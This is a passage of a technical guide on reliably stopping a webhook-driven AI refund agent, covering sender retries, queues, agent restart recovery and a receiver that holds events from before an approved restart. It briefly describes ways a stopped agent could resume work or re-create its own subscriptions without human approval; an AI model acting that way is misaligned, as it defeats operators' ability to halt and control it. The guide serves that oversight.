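Stripe's guidance treats all codes in the 400s as failures, with no exception for 410. Shopify and Telegram likewise count any response outside the 200s as a failure. Zendesk, which makes help-desk software, apparently did not stop sending after a 410 either as of October 2025, when a user requested the feature in *Auto-disable webhooks that receive HTTP 410 Gone* (2025). So if the refund agent's receiver answered 410 all weekend, Svix would stop sending but Stripe would keep retrying.

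A 410 only takes effect when the sender next attempts a delivery. If the operators return 410 for ten minutes on Friday evening and no event arrives in that time, the subscription stays active. A 410 that has taken effect is a firmer stop than a shutdown, because restarting the machine doesn't undo it. Someone has to re-enable the webhook at the sender, and Smartsheet also requires a verification step.

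Svix's *Delivery Control* describes a more precise signal, a header called webhook-delivery that a receiver can add to its response. The value "disable" disables the endpoint, and "abort-message" cancels the remaining retries of the message Svix just sent. "abort-message" does nothing if the response also acknowledges the event, since there would be no retries to cancel. Operators can therefore pair it with an error code to refuse old events one at a time while keeping the subscription active. Svix would presumably not log those events as delivered, so its record would be more accurate than if the receiver had acknowledged and discarded them.

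### Acknowledging events without acting on them

Operators can also replace the receiver with a small program that accepts every event by returning 200 and does nothing else. This empties the sender's backlog, but only as fast as the retries arrive. Stripe may not make its last retry of a Friday evening event until Monday evening, so the program has to run for three days to catch everything. Each success also ends the run of failures that might otherwise lead the sender to disable the endpoint.

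The drawback is that the sender's records no longer show which events the agent missed. Stripe's recovery procedure filters for events with a pending or failed delivery. A discarded refund request has neither, unless another endpoint also missed it, so a developer who follows the procedure on Monday could get an empty list and conclude that the agent missed nothing.

To find the discarded events, the developer has to leave out that filter and list all events of the relevant types since the stop. Operators should write down the ID of the last event the agent handled before the stop, so that the list can start there. Otherwise, they must work out the starting point from the agent's own records. Stripe's 30-day limit applies here too. If a sender offers no such list, discarding an event may destroy the only copy the shop could have recovered.

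Discarding also works badly for the few kinds of event where Stripe waits for the receiver's answer, such as a request to authorise a card purchase in real time. Operators should check what Stripe does when it receives a bare 200 with no decision, because a customer may be waiting to pay.

A safer version of the small program stores each event before acknowledging it. The sender then won't resend the event, and the shop has a complete copy that it can inspect, filter or delete. This only counts as a stop if the agent can't read the store. If the program writes to the agent's normal work queue, Monday's restart gives the agent 63 hours of events at once. A separate store that nothing reads automatically avoids this. It will hold customers' names and payment details, so it needs the same protection as the shop's main database.

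Some receivers acknowledge and discard old events without anyone intending it. *Slack Events*, from the documentation for the agent framework Agno, describes a receiver for messages from the workplace chat service Slack. Slack retries if it gets no answer within three seconds, so the receiver acknowledges each new event immediately and does the work in the background. Slack labels each retry with a number, and the receiver treats any labelled event as a duplicate, returning 200 and ignoring it.

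That assumption is wrong whenever the receiver was down for the first attempt. The retry is then the only copy that arrives, and the receiver discards it. This happens to help after a deliberate stop, because Slack's retries can't restart the agent, but after a crash it loses customers' messages that Slack records as delivered.

### Disabling the endpoint at Stripe

Operators can also disable the endpoint in Stripe's settings. If a retry is due while the endpoint is disabled, Stripe cancels it and all later retries for the same event. If operators re-enable the endpoint before the next retry is due, Stripe sends that retry as scheduled.

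Suppose the shop's receiver had a fault on Friday afternoon, so at 18:00 three events are waiting at Stripe, with their next retries due at 18:04, 18:40 and 23:00. The operators disable the endpoint at 18:00 and re-enable it at 18:10, thinking this has cleared the backlog. Stripe permanently cancels the first event's retries. The other two events arrive at 18:40 and 23:00, and the agent acts on both.

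A short disablement tends to leave the oldest events queued. A ten-minute disablement has a one-in-six chance of covering a retry if an event's retries are an hour apart, but only a one-in-60 chance if they are ten hours apart. The gaps grow with each failure, so the events that have been failing longest, whose contents are also the most out of date, are the most likely to stay queued.

None of these events survives a three-day disablement. Stripe retries an event for at most three days, so any retry still pending at 18:00 on Friday is due before 18:00 on Monday. When the first of an event's remaining retries comes due, Stripe cancels the rest. The example's 63-hour weekend would almost certainly be long enough too, because an event could survive it only if Stripe left more than 63 hours before the next retry.

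Operators don't always need to wait three days. Before disabling the endpoint, they can look up when each pending event is next due, then keep the endpoint disabled until safely after the latest of those times. In the example, they could re-enable it shortly after 23:00. This works because each event needs only one retry to fall within the disabled period.

This cancels only automatic retries. Someone can still resend an event by hand, or fetch it with a script, for as long as Stripe keeps it. Stripe's rule also doesn't cover events created while the endpoint is disabled. Stripe doesn't attempt deliveries to a disabled endpoint, so it probably never tries to send these events, and they may be missing from the list of undelivered events. As with discarded events, the developer should recover them by listing all events since the stop.

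Disabling the endpoint also keeps the refund agent from resuming work when the engineer restarts the machine on Monday. The receiver comes back, but the endpoint is still disabled at Stripe, so no events arrive. To restart the agent's work, someone would have to re-enable the endpoint in Stripe, and would be much more likely to ask why it was off.

Svix also stops attempting deliveries when someone disables or removes an endpoint. Its guidance doesn't include Stripe's rule that a missed retry cancels the rest, so re-enabling the endpoint may not have the same effect there.

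Some senders soon disable subscriptions on their own. According to Slack's *app_rate_limited*, Slack may limit or disable an app's event subscriptions if the app fails to answer enough of the past hour's deliveries with a 200. *What happens with webhooks after retries are exhausted?* (sgolux, 2023) reports that Smartsheet retries most errors 14 times, then disables the whole webhook rather than just dropping the event. Shutting down an agent may therefore end delivery from either company, but the sender controls when, so an operator who needs the agent to stay stopped shouldn't rely on the sender to disable delivery.

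### Moving or abandoning a Shopify subscription

Operators sometimes move a subscription to a different address, such as that of a program that stores events. Shopify retries events at their original address, so the move only affects later events. If the operators change the address at 18:30 on Friday, Shopify keeps retrying an event that failed at 18:10 on the old server until about 22:10. If somebody restarts that server at 20:00, the agent could start work on the event even though Shopify's settings show only the new address.

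Shopify advises developers who move a subscription to a new address to keep both endpoints active for a short time. To stop a system, they instead need to keep the old server off, or have it store events without acting on them, until the last retry has passed. Shopify's advice doesn't cover deleting a subscription, so the same precaution is sensible there.

Other operators leave the old address failing and wait for Shopify to remove the subscription. In *Forcing webhook uninstall via 404 not working as expected*, Ishaan_Shettigar describes trying this with about 100 shops whose subscriptions still pointed to a retired service. For many of them, the developer no longer had the valid access tokens needed to delete a subscription. The developer therefore had the old service return 404 Not Found to every webhook, expecting Shopify to remove each subscription after eight failures.

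After a week, Shopify had removed the subscriptions of two or three shops. The developer could see seventh and eighth attempts in the logs, followed by new events and new attempts. A Shopify employee called the result strange and referred the case to support. Another developer replied that one successful delivery resets the count of failures, but that explains little here if the service really answered 404 every time. Nobody in the thread identified a cause. This is one developer's experience, but it shows that operators can't count on Shopify to remove a subscription after eight failures. Any server that later answered at the old address would have received events from nearly all of those shops.

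The case also shows why operators should delete subscriptions before they revoke credentials. A second developer in the thread cleared the tokens of shops that had uninstalled the app, then found that the shops' webhooks were still active. The developer can get a new token by asking a shop to sign in again if it still has the app installed, but otherwise has to wait for Shopify or contact support. A GitLab user describes the same problem in *Request to add ability of webhook target to unsubscribe*. An integration whose owner has lost access to a project can no longer do its job there, but it can't remove its own webhook either.

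Revoking the agent's credentials is a natural first step in an emergency because it limits what the agent can do. But if the same credentials manage the subscriptions, revoking them also removes the easiest way to stop the events.

### When the backlog is in the shop's own queue

The standard advice is for a receiver to acknowledge events first and process them later, which moves the backlog into the shop's own queue. If the shop stops only the agent on Friday and leaves the receiver running, events collect in that queue all weekend. Stripe's three-day limit no longer applies to these events, and the shop's queue determines how long they last.

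The backlog also returns more abruptly, because an agent connected to a full queue can start on the whole weekend's work immediately, whereas Stripe would have spread its retries over many hours.

Stripe can send events straight to Amazon EventBridge or Azure Event Grid, which pass events between programs in the cloud, so some shops have no receiver to switch off. Shutting down their servers doesn't affect delivery, and operators have to look for the backlog in the cloud account.

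Amazon Web Services (AWS) also offers Lambda, which runs a piece of code, called a function, whenever an event arrives. In asynchronous mode, Lambda puts the event in its own queue and runs the function later. AWS's *How Lambda handles errors and retries with asynchronous invocation* describes retry rules that depend on the fault. If the function returns an error or times out, Lambda by default retries it after one minute and again two minutes later. A refund run that an operator interrupts could therefore restart a minute later if Lambda registers the interruption as an error.

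If too many copies of the function are already running, Lambda holds the event back, which AWS calls throttling. It returns the event to the queue and retries for up to six hours by default, at intervals that grow from one second to five minutes. After that, it discards the event unless the operators have set up a place to store it.

Operators can stop a function completely by setting its reserved concurrency, the number of copies that may run at once, to zero. According to AWS's *Capturing records of Lambda asynchronous invocations*, Lambda then sends new events, without any retries, to a dead-letter queue or another destination for failed events, if the operators have set one up. A dead-letter queue stores events that a system could not deliver or process. The agent cannot receive these events until someone retrieves them or connects the queue or other destination to a function.

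Operators should check three things before relying on this:

1. The store has to exist and accept events. If Lambda lacks permission to write to the dead-letter queue, or the event is too large for it, Lambda deletes the event and records only an error count. With no store at all, operators should expect to lose the events.
2. Nothing should be reading from the store. AWS suggests connecting a dead-letter queue to a Lambda function to reprocess its events. If the shop has already connected one to a second function that can start the agent, setting the first function to zero just sends the work by another route.
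3. The rule covers new events in asynchronous mode. AWS doesn't explain what happens to events already in Lambda's queue when the setting changes, so it is safest to assume that they can run for another six hours if someone restores the old setting.

Cui contradicts AWS on this point in *Here is one of the most misunderstood aspects of AWS Lambda*, writing that Lambda still accepts events when reserved concurrency is zero, returns them to its internal queue and retries them for up to six hours. Cui cites AWS's rule for ordinary throttling, but AWS's note specifically covers a setting of zero, so the note is the better guide.

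If Cui is right, restoring the function on Monday at 09:00 releases every event that arrived after 03:00, and most of them run within about five minutes. But if AWS is right, those events are in the dead-letter queue with the rest of the weekend's events, and none runs automatically. A team can check which is right for its own account in a few minutes by setting a harmless test function to zero, sending it one event and looking in the dead-letter queue.

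Cui also explains that EventBridge can retry a failed delivery for 24 hours, but it counts the delivery as successful once Lambda accepts the event, so it doesn't hold the event any longer. In a chain from Stripe to EventBridge to Lambda, each service is done with the event when the next one accepts it. During a stop, the event therefore waits at the end of the chain, and neither Stripe's log nor EventBridge's will show that it is waiting.

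GitHub Actions can create a similar queue for coding agents. A company can run GitHub's automated jobs on its own machine, called a self-hosted runner. If operators switch off the runner, jobs that need it wait at GitHub, and the runner can pick them up when it comes back on. Operators should cancel the waiting jobs before turning the runner on again, because the jobs may not have expired.

### Agents that a vendor hosts

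Some vendors run the whole agent, including the receiver. The customer gets a web address to register with the sender and perhaps a button to pause the agent. The button's name doesn't show what happens to events that arrive during a pause. The vendor's receiver might refuse them, acknowledge and drop them, or acknowledge and hold them until the customer resumes the agent. Old work can restart if the receiver holds events, or if it refuses them, because the sender keeps retrying.

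The customer doesn't choose the status codes either. In *Custom App Dedicated Webhook URL returns HTTP 410 during webhook verification*, a developer reports that an address hosted by Make, an automation platform, returned 410 to both a verification request and a manual test. The report doesn't include a confirmed cause. If a sender ends subscriptions when it receives a 410, an unexpected one like this could end the customer's subscription.

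Customers can test what a pause does by pausing the agent, sending it one harmless event, checking whether the sender records a success or a failure, and then resuming the agent. If the sender records a success and the agent runs after it is resumed, the vendor held the event. If there isn't time to test, disabling the subscription at the sender stops new events however the vendor's pause works.

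### A recommended order

For the refund agent, the operators would do best to stop the work first, then the source of new events, and only then the credentials and servers:

1. Stop the agent from starting or continuing runs, and write down the stop time and the ID of the last event it handled from each sender.
2. Note which events are pending at each sender and when their next retries are due. Stripe and Telegram both provide some of this while the receiver is off.
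3. Disable the subscription at every sender, using an account that doesn't depend on the agent's credentials. At senders that offer no later list of events, send them to a separate store instead if the shop needs to keep them.
4. Turn off anything that can request or recreate events, such as GitHub's redelivery script or a reconciliation job.
5. Disconnect the agent from the shop's own queues, and check that no other program reads from them or from the dead-letter queues.
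6. Keep the old address off, or answering without starting work, until the last pending retry has passed.
7. Revoke the agent's credentials and shut down its servers.

If the agent is doing serious harm, the operators may have to revoke its credentials immediately, even though this makes removing subscriptions harder. They can avoid this problem by setting up separate credentials for managing subscriptions beforehand.

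The subscription comes before the server in this order because a restart can accidentally undo a server shutdown. Reversing a change at the sender normally takes a deliberate act, though this depends on who or what can make changes there.

### Who should be able to create subscriptions

Disabling one endpoint doesn't help if the agent, or a script that deploys it, can create another. Stripe's webhook_read permission only lets a program list endpoints and look up their settings, but webhook_write lets it create or change endpoints that subscribe to any event in the account. A program with webhook_write can also read the contents of any event, even without access to the customer or payment that the event describes.

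Stripe advises developers to set up endpoints by hand in the Dashboard and to avoid webhook_write where possible. If a program must manage endpoints, Stripe recommends giving it a separate restricted key and protecting that key like an administrator's password. Stripe is mainly concerned with access to data, but the advice also applies to a stopped agent. An agent with webhook_write could subscribe a new endpoint to refund events while the old one stayed disabled, and an operator who checked only the old one would find nothing wrong.

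Svix introduced Webhooks AutoConfig partly because engineers who write receivers often lack permission to change subscriptions and have to ask another team. With AutoConfig, the receiver's code specifies its own address and the events it needs. Svix's *Receiving with Webhooks AutoConfig* explains that the sender's settings then change automatically when the code changes. This is convenient in normal work, but after a stop, having to ask another team is a useful safeguard. If operators redirect the subscription to a holding address, a later update of the receiver might change it back. A team that uses AutoConfig should test whether an update reverses the redirect or re-enables a disabled endpoint.

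The refund shop should give permission to create, change and enable subscriptions only to the few people who can approve a restart, not to the agent or the scripts that install its updates. The engineers on duty can have webhook_read, which is enough to check that every endpoint is still disabled.

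## Refusing old events when the receiver comes back

Disabling a subscription works only until somebody enables it again, and operators may have overlooked one of the places where events wait. The receiver itself should therefore check whether an event dates from the halted period and, if so, not start an agent run for it. Many receivers already reject requests more than five minutes old, but they can still accept an old event sent in a new request because they check only the age of the request.

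### What the five-minute check measures

Stripe puts a timestamp and a signature in a header of every webhook. To make the signature, it joins the timestamp, a full stop and the request body into one string, then computes a code from that string and the endpoint's signing secret. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret. If the results match, nobody has altered the body or the timestamp. By default, Stripe's libraries also reject a webhook if its timestamp differs from the current time by more than five minutes.

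The time limit guards against replay attacks, in which someone captures a genuine request and sends it again later. It doesn't block retries of old events, because Stripe generates a new timestamp and signature for every attempt. If a customer disputes a payment on Saturday at 14:00 and a retry reaches the shop's receiver on Monday at 11:30, the timestamp in the header is Monday 11:30, so the request passes the check even though the event is 45 and a half hours old.

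A stricter time limit doesn't help, because every retry has a fresh timestamp. An operator who sets the limit to zero to make the time check as strict as possible actually turns it off.

The limit does affect copies that the shop makes itself. If the operators save the weekend's requests and later send them to the receiver unchanged, the libraries will reject them because the signatures will be days old. Removing the limit would fix this but also allow replay attacks. It is safer to check each signature once, when the event first arrives, and record that it passed.

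### Comparing the creation time with the restart time

The receiver needs to know when the sender created the event. Stripe includes this time in the event body's "created" field and never changes an event after creating it. Shopify sends the time in the X-Shopify-Triggered-At header, which developers can use to judge whether a retried webhook is out of date.

An age test compares this time with the restart time and holds any event from before the restart. It doesn't need the stop time, because an event from Friday afternoon that the agent never handled should be held just like one from Saturday. The test also catches first deliveries that arrive late, which a check for failed attempts would miss. Because the restart time is fixed, the test doesn't interfere with normal work afterwards. If the receiver crashes for three hours the following week, the retries from those three hours still get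 through, whereas a rule like "refuse anything over an hour old" would block most of them.

The people who approve the restart have to set the restart time. If the receiver uses its own start time, Monday's accidental restart sets the restart time to 09:00, and every event created after that starts an agent run. The operators should store the restart time where updates and service restarts can't change it, and clear it as part of the stop. While no restart time is set, the receiver holds every event, however new.

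In pseudocode, the receiver's logic is:

```
when a webhook arrives:
    if the signature check fails:
        answer 400 and stop

    id      = the event's ID
    created = the event's creation time
    restart = the approved restart time    (empty during a stop)

    if restart is empty, or created is missing, or created < restart:
        save the event in the holding store, once per id
        if the save fails, answer 500 and stop
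        answer 200 and stop

    if id is in the record of handled events:
        answer 200 and stop

    in one step, add id to the record and the event to the agent's queue
    if that fails, answer 500 and stop
    answer 200
```

The receiver checks the signature first because anyone who knows the address could otherwise send an event with an invented creation time. It saves an old event before acknowledging it, so that if the save fails, it can return a 500 and the sender will keep the event in its retry cycle. The receiver doesn't add a held event's ID to the record of handled events, because it would then treat the event as a duplicate if the operators later released it.

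Suppose the operators discover on Monday that the receiver is running, finish their investigation and approve a restart for Tuesday at 10:00. Three events then go through the logic like this:

| Event | Created | Arrives | Signature check | Restart time on arrival | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed payment, on an automatic retry | Saturday 14:00 | Monday 11:30 | Passes | Empty | Held |
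| Disputed payment that an engineer resends by hand | Friday 17:55 | Tuesday 14:00 | Passes | Tuesday 10:00 | Held |
| New refund request | Tuesday 10:05 | Tuesday 10:05 | Passes | Tuesday 10:00 | Starts an agent run |

A new request from Monday at noon would also be held, even though it arrived within seconds, because nobody had approved a restart yet.

Developers who use Stripe's libraries may already be able to run the test in preHandle, a function that Stripe says runs before any code for specific event types and can halt an event without raising an error. In Stripe's example, the receiver then acknowledges the event by returning a 200, so the function must save the event before halting it or the event will be lost.

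The receiver can only test events as they arrive. A refund request it accepted on Friday at 17:59 is already in the shop's own queue, so the code that passes events from that queue to the agent needs to make the same comparison.

### Missing times and wrong clocks

Some events lack a reliable creation time. Telegram dates each message by when it was sent and records edits under a separate date. If a customer writes on Monday at noon and corrects the order number on Tuesday at 11:00, a receiver that reads only the first date will refuse a current request. An update can also refer to a message that has been deleted or that the bot can't access, and Telegram sets that message's date to 0. Many programs read 0 as January 1, 1970, so the age test would hold the event, but code that treats 0 as "no date" and skips the test would let it through. Holding events of unknown age takes staff a little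 time, while a wrong refund may be hard to recover.

Telegram also numbers its updates in sequence, so the operators could use the last number before the restart as the boundary. This fails if there are no updates for a week, because Telegram then picks the next number at random.

Stripe warns developers not to use "created" to order events or identify duplicates, because it records only whole seconds and separate events can share a timestamp. The age test does neither, and the rounding affects it only for events created in the same second as the restart.

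Clock error can matter more, because the sender's clock sets the creation time but the shop's clock usually sets the restart time. If the shop's clock is three minutes slow, the shop records a 10:00 approval as 09:57, and the receiver accepts events from the last three minutes of the stop. If the clock is fast, the receiver holds a few new events unnecessarily, which is less serious. A clock more than five minutes fast is also easy to notice, because Stripe's libraries will reject every delivery as too old. A slow clock may not cause any rejections if the code only checks whether timestamps are too old.

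Stripe recommends keeping the server's clock accurate with the Network Time Protocol. The operators can also add a few minutes to the restart time and have staff handle any events created in those minutes. Alternatively, they can create a harmless event at the sender when they approve the restart, such as a test customer record, and use its creation time as the boundary, so that the boundary and the creation times of other events all come from the sender's clock.

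### New events from old work

An event can be new and still result from work the agent did before the stop. Suppose the agent issues a refund on Friday at 17:50, ten minutes before the operators stop it for making mistakes. On Tuesday at 11:00 the customer's bank returns the money, and the shop receives a new event reporting a failed refund. The event has a new ID and a creation time after the restart, so it passes both the age test and the duplicate check. The agent may then retry the refund, even though the original refund may have been one of the mistakes that led to the stop. A customer's reply on Tuesday to an email the agent sent on Friday can also pass both checks.

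Fetching the object's current state before acting removes some of the danger. Stripe sends events in two formats. A snapshot event contains a copy of the object, such as a payment or dispute, as it was when Stripe created the event. A thin event mainly identifies the object, and the receiver's code fetches the latest version from Stripe. Code that receives a snapshot can do the same. If an employee refunded a customer by hand on Saturday, the agent's code finds that refund and doesn't issue another, even if the event still describes an open case.

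This works when someone has already dealt with the matter and the sender's records show it. It can't show whether anyone wants the agent to act. If the operators deliberately left an order unrefunded while they investigated, its record looks the same as one nobody had got round to. In the failed refund above, the current state matches the event because the refund failed and the customer doesn't have the money.

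The current state can also contain the agent's own errors. If the agent wrongly marked a parcel as returned on Friday, then on Tuesday the order still shows it as returned, and a new refund request looks justified. A colleague or a second agent run can also issue the refund in the seconds between the agent's check and its own payment.

The age test matters more for thin events, because an agent that starts from a three-day-old thin event sees today's data and can't tell from it that the request is old. The receiver has to test the event's age before it fetches anything.

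To catch new events caused by old work, the operators can list the orders and customers the agent was dealing with shortly before the stop. The receiver then holds any event about them, whatever its date, until a person clears the case. The list will be incomplete if the agent's records are poor, but even a rough one would have caught the failed refund.

### Duplicate checks and their expiry

A duplicate check doesn't replace the age test, because it can't block events the agent never handled. It also blocks events the agent did handle only while its record of them lasts.

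Hookdeck's *How to Implement Webhook Idempotency*, a guide from a company that sells webhook software, advises developers to keep the record of each event for longer than the sender keeps retrying. That may not be long enough if people can request redelivery after the retries end. Stripe's command-line tool can resend an event for 30 days, so if the receiver kept the record for four days, just longer than the automatic retries, it would have no record of the event for the remaining 26 days.

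*Redriving Webhook Events*, a guide to a framework for building GitHub Apps on Amazon's cloud, says the receiver records each delivery's ID for 24 hours, but GitHub allows redelivery for three days. Suppose a receiver relied on this record alone to detect duplicates. An event arrives on Friday at 17:50 and the agent handles it, but the acknowledgement reaches GitHub too late, so GitHub logs a failure. The receiver goes down at 18:00. GitHub's redelivery script gets through on Monday at 12:40. The record expired on Saturday at 17:50, so the agent does the work again.

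The framework avoids this by keeping a second record, which never expires, in the code that does the work. A developer who wants to run an old event again has to delete that record first. For an agent that can move money, a permanent record of IDs is worth the small amount of storage.

A restart can also erase the record. Stripe's example for preHandle keeps the IDs in the program's memory, though Stripe recommends in a code comment that production systems use something more durable. If a developer copies the example unchanged, the record will be empty when the retries begin to arrive on Monday at 09:00.

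Hookdeck recommends that the receiver record an event's ID before acting on it, because a program that sends an email and then crashes before recording the ID will send the email again on the next retry. But if the program crashes after recording the ID and before acting, the event is on record and the work is undone. Stripe's sample code marks an event as "processing" before the work and "processed" after it, and skips events with either mark. If the operators kill the agent in the middle of a refund, retries of that event will do nothing, and somebody has to search for events still marked "processing" to find the unfinished refund.

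It is also hard to choose which details to compare when checking for duplicates. Stripe sometimes creates two events with different IDs for one change, and suggests identifying these duplicates by the object's ID and the event type. But two genuine changes to the same object may also match on both, so a developer who applies this rule to every event could drop real ones. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people use through chat apps, had a similar fault. GitLab's *Zalo replay dedupe keys could suppress messages across chats or senders* (2026) reports that before version 2026.4.2, OpenClaw's duplicate check for the messaging app Zalo didn't properly separate different chats and senders, so it could drop a genuine message that matched one from another conversation.

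### Discarding Telegram's backlog

Telegram lets a bot's owner discard waiting updates before they reach the receiver. The commands that set up and remove a webhook, setWebhook and deleteWebhook, both accept an option called drop_pending_updates that discards all pending updates.

innoswarz, in *Telegram Trigger Node setWebhook drop_pending_updates=true?*, describes what can happen without it. innoswarz used n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, and had switched off a workflow that started whenever a Telegram message arrived. Telegram stored the messages sent to the bot in the meantime, and its count of pending updates grew. When innoswarz switched the workflow back on, it processed all of them at once.

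innoswarz remembered earlier versions of n8n handling only new messages and asked whether this was a bug in version 1.91.3. Another forum member doubted that anything relevant had changed in n8n and pointed to drop_pending_updates. n8n's Telegram trigger had no setting for it, so innoswarz decided to add a separate step that calls deleteWebhook before switching a workflow on again.

Calling deleteWebhook with drop_pending_updates just before the restart is right, because clearing the backlog at the start of a stop isn't enough. Telegram stores updates even when the bot has no webhook, so deleting the webhook on Friday doesn't prevent a new backlog the way disabling a Stripe endpoint does. By Monday, the queue holds the last 24 hours of updates. Setting drop_pending_updates in the setWebhook call that turns delivery back on is slightly better, because a message that arrives between a separate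 deleteWebhook call and the restart stays in the queue.

Discarding leaves the shop with no copy of what its customers wrote. The operators can save the messages first:

1. Delete the webhook without the drop option, so that a program can request the updates directly.
2. Request the pending updates with the getUpdates command, which returns up to 100 at a time, and save each batch. Requesting the next batch confirms the previous one, and Telegram won't return it again.
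3. Once the restart has approval, set the webhook again with drop_pending_updates, which discards anything that came in after the last batch.

A normal agent program may be set up to accept old events. Nous Research's *Telegram Setup* explains that its Hermes Agent program, by default, keeps messages sent while it was off and answers them in order when it starts. This suits someone who shuts down a desktop computer overnight, but the guide warns that "time-sensitive commands sent during a long outage will run on boot". The `drop_pending_on_cold_boot` setting discards the backlog instead.

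That setting applies only when the program starts. If Hermes keeps running through a network outage, it preserves the queue regardless of the setting. Operators who stop the agent by unplugging its network connection can therefore expect it to answer the waiting messages when the connection returns.

Hermes also keeps the IDs of handled updates for 24 hours, the longest that Telegram holds an undelivered update. This is a sensible length for Telegram, which has no manual redelivery. Nous Research describes the protection as limited, since Hermes can't recognise repeats if it can't read the file of IDs.

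The same guide recommends webhooks for certain cloud hosts because an incoming web request can wake a suspended machine there. If operators stop an agent on such a host only by suspending its machine, the sender's next retry may wake the machine and restart the agent, even if no engineer does anything.

### OpenClaw's age limit for iMessages

OpenClaw takes a middle course with messages from Apple's iMessage service by suppressing any newly arriving message sent more than about 15 minutes earlier. Apple can deliver many old messages at once when its push service recovers from a fault, which OpenClaw's *iMessage message behavior* calls a "backlog bomb".

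OpenClaw accepts older messages if it missed them while it was off. At startup, it finds the last message it had recorded in the Mac's message database and goes through the later ones, accepting those up to about two hours old from the latest 500 entries. It keeps the IDs of up to 10,000 handled messages for about four hours, which is longer than the recovery period. If OpenClaw runs on a different machine and connects to the Mac remotely, it can't read the database, so the 15-minute limit applies to all messages.

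OpenClaw adds a log entry each time it refuses a message, recording when the message was sent, which of the two limits applied and a running total of refusals. Operators can see that the program is refusing messages and roughly how many. If a receiver drops old events without logging them, operators can't tell it from one that has received none.

Suppose the refund agent ran on OpenClaw and customers reached it by iMessage. When it came back on Monday at 09:00, it would refuse Saturday's requests but act on one from 07:30, although nobody had approved a restart. After a stop of 90 minutes, it could act on everything it had missed, up to the 500-entry limit. An age limit keeps the agent from acting on very old requests, but the receiver also needs the approved restart time to keep a stopped agent from resuming work without approval.

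OpenClaw's defaults have also changed. As of May 2026, OpenClaw's *iMessage* described the recovery of missed messages as optional and off by default. Recovery is now always on, and OpenClaw has retired the setting that turned it off. The developers seem to have decided that losing recent messages was worse than answering them late, which is reasonable for a personal assistant. But an operator who relied on the old default could update the program and find that it acts on messages from the last two hours of a stop.

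The age limit doesn't apply to every app. OpenClaw's *Telegram message behavior* describes a durable queue, processed in order for each chat, and mentions no age limit. A stop tested with iMessage may therefore behave differently with Telegram.

### What refusing costs

Refusing an old event means a customer waits longer or never gets an answer. Someone who wrote to the shop's Telegram bot on Sunday saw the message go through and has no reason to send it again. If the operators drop the pending updates, neither the customer nor the shop's staff will know that a request went missing. Saving the events avoids this loss only if somebody reads them. If a disputed payment has a deadline for the shop's reply, the shop can lose the money whether the event was discarded or saved but never read.

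Cancellations need more care, because ignoring one can lead the agent to do something nobody wants any more. Suppose a customer asks for a replacement on Friday at 17:30, and the agent schedules it for Tuesday afternoon. The customer cancels on Saturday. The receiver holds the cancellation because it is older than the restart time, but the scheduled replacement is in the agent's records and never passes through the receiver. On Tuesday the agent sends the replacement.

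The same can happen with a command to stop. In OpenClaw's Telegram chats, a stop command cancels text waiting in the same conversation. If a user makes a request at 17:59, the program goes down, and the user sends a stop command at 18:01, the request may already be in OpenClaw's own queue while the command is still at Telegram. Dropping the pending updates would then remove the command and leave the request.

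For a personal chatbot, discarding the backlog is often good enough, since the owner knows about the stop and can ask again. The refund shop should hold its events and deal with the cancellations first. As cancellations arrive, a simple program without a language model can mark each order so that the agent can't act on it. The program should do nothing else, because fully processing a cancelled order might itself trigger a refund. Senders don't always deliver events in sequence, so a cancellation can arrive before the request it cancels, and the mark has to stay on the order until a staff member removes it.

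## Keeping interrupted agent runs from resuming at startup

The receiver's age test can't catch requests that the receiver accepted before the stop, or runs that the stop interrupted. Both are stored in the agent program's own database, and some programs continue that work when they start.

The sender's records don't show this risk, because the sender already counts these events as delivered. Nous Research's *Webhooks* explains that on some routes Hermes Agent answers with status 202 ("accepted") before doing any work. Wilson, writing for Hookdeck, says the program's built-in receiver works this way in general.

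The agent program OpenClaw resumes such leftover work unless the operators have arranged otherwise. If Hermes Agent, another agent program, can't determine a run's outcome, it holds the run until a person deals with it.

### What OpenClaw resumes

OpenClaw's main program, the Gateway, receives messages and starts agent runs. When someone shuts it down normally, it stops taking new input, marks each main conversation that has work in progress in its database, and aborts the runs. At the next start, according to OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, each marked conversation gets one new message, which notifies the agent of the restart and includes the instruction "Resume your work: check the current state of anything that was in progress".

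When OpenClaw resumes an interrupted run, the agent has to work out what is left to do from the conversation transcript. OpenClaw does not replay the customer's original request or the unfinished tool call. It also doesn't guarantee that an action happens exactly once, so the agent may repeat a half-finished refund if it doesn't check carefully what was already done.

| State at the stop | What happens at the next start |
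| --- | --- |
| Main run in progress | The agent gets one message telling it to check and continue |
| Accepted user messages waiting in the queue | They run in order, after that message |
| Sub-agent (a helper that the main agent started) in progress | The sub-agent stays stopped, and the main agent gets the message |
| Scheduled agent job in progress | The job gets one fresh retry if it hadn't begun to deliver its result |
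| Scheduled command or script in progress | OpenClaw doesn't repeat it |
| Conversation with no work in progress or waiting | Nothing |

The main agent can read a stopped sub-agent's transcript, decide that the task is unfinished and start a replacement.

Killing the program doesn't prevent this. A killed program can't write markers, but OpenClaw also records each run when it begins and keeps a history of its starts and stops. At the next start, it looks for runs that have no recorded end and began in a period that ended in a crash, and it sends those conversations the same message. It selects runs by which crash interrupted them, with no general limit on how long ago the crash happened, so an operator who kills the program on Friday should expect the work to resume when it restarts on Monday. OpenClaw leaves older orphaned runs stopped, and it can't recover unmarked runs without a history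 of its starts.

A shutdown may leave a conversation with the status "killed", which looks final, but OpenClaw still resumes the work if there is also a shutdown marker.

OpenClaw rechecks permissions before it resumes anything. If an employee asked for the work and the shop has since removed that employee's access, the run stays stopped. If no person started the conversation, it continues under the system's ordinary authority, and this probably applies to a refund run started by a webhook.

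Scheduled jobs follow separate rules. According to *How automations work*, OpenClaw limits the fresh retry to agent jobs that run at set times, that nobody has changed or disabled, and that the restart interrupted before delivery, meaning before the result was sent to a chat. For example, a nightly job might issue twelve refunds and then post a summary for the staff. If the program dies after the ninth refund, the job qualifies for a retry because nothing has reached the chat. OpenClaw asks the agent to reconcile the earlier work first, but the nine completed refunds don't block the retry.

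Pressing Stop on a running job prevents a retry of that run. But a recurring job keeps its next scheduled time, so it also needs to be disabled.

OpenClaw's *Manage automations* describes two settings that turn off all automatic jobs, `cron.enabled: false` and `OPENCLAW_SKIP_CRON=1`. People can still start jobs by hand with either one set. A third setting, `cron.skipMissedJobs`, only makes recurring jobs skip the runs they missed while the program was off. Missed one-time jobs still run, and recurring jobs resume at their next scheduled time.

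### Ending old work with a new token

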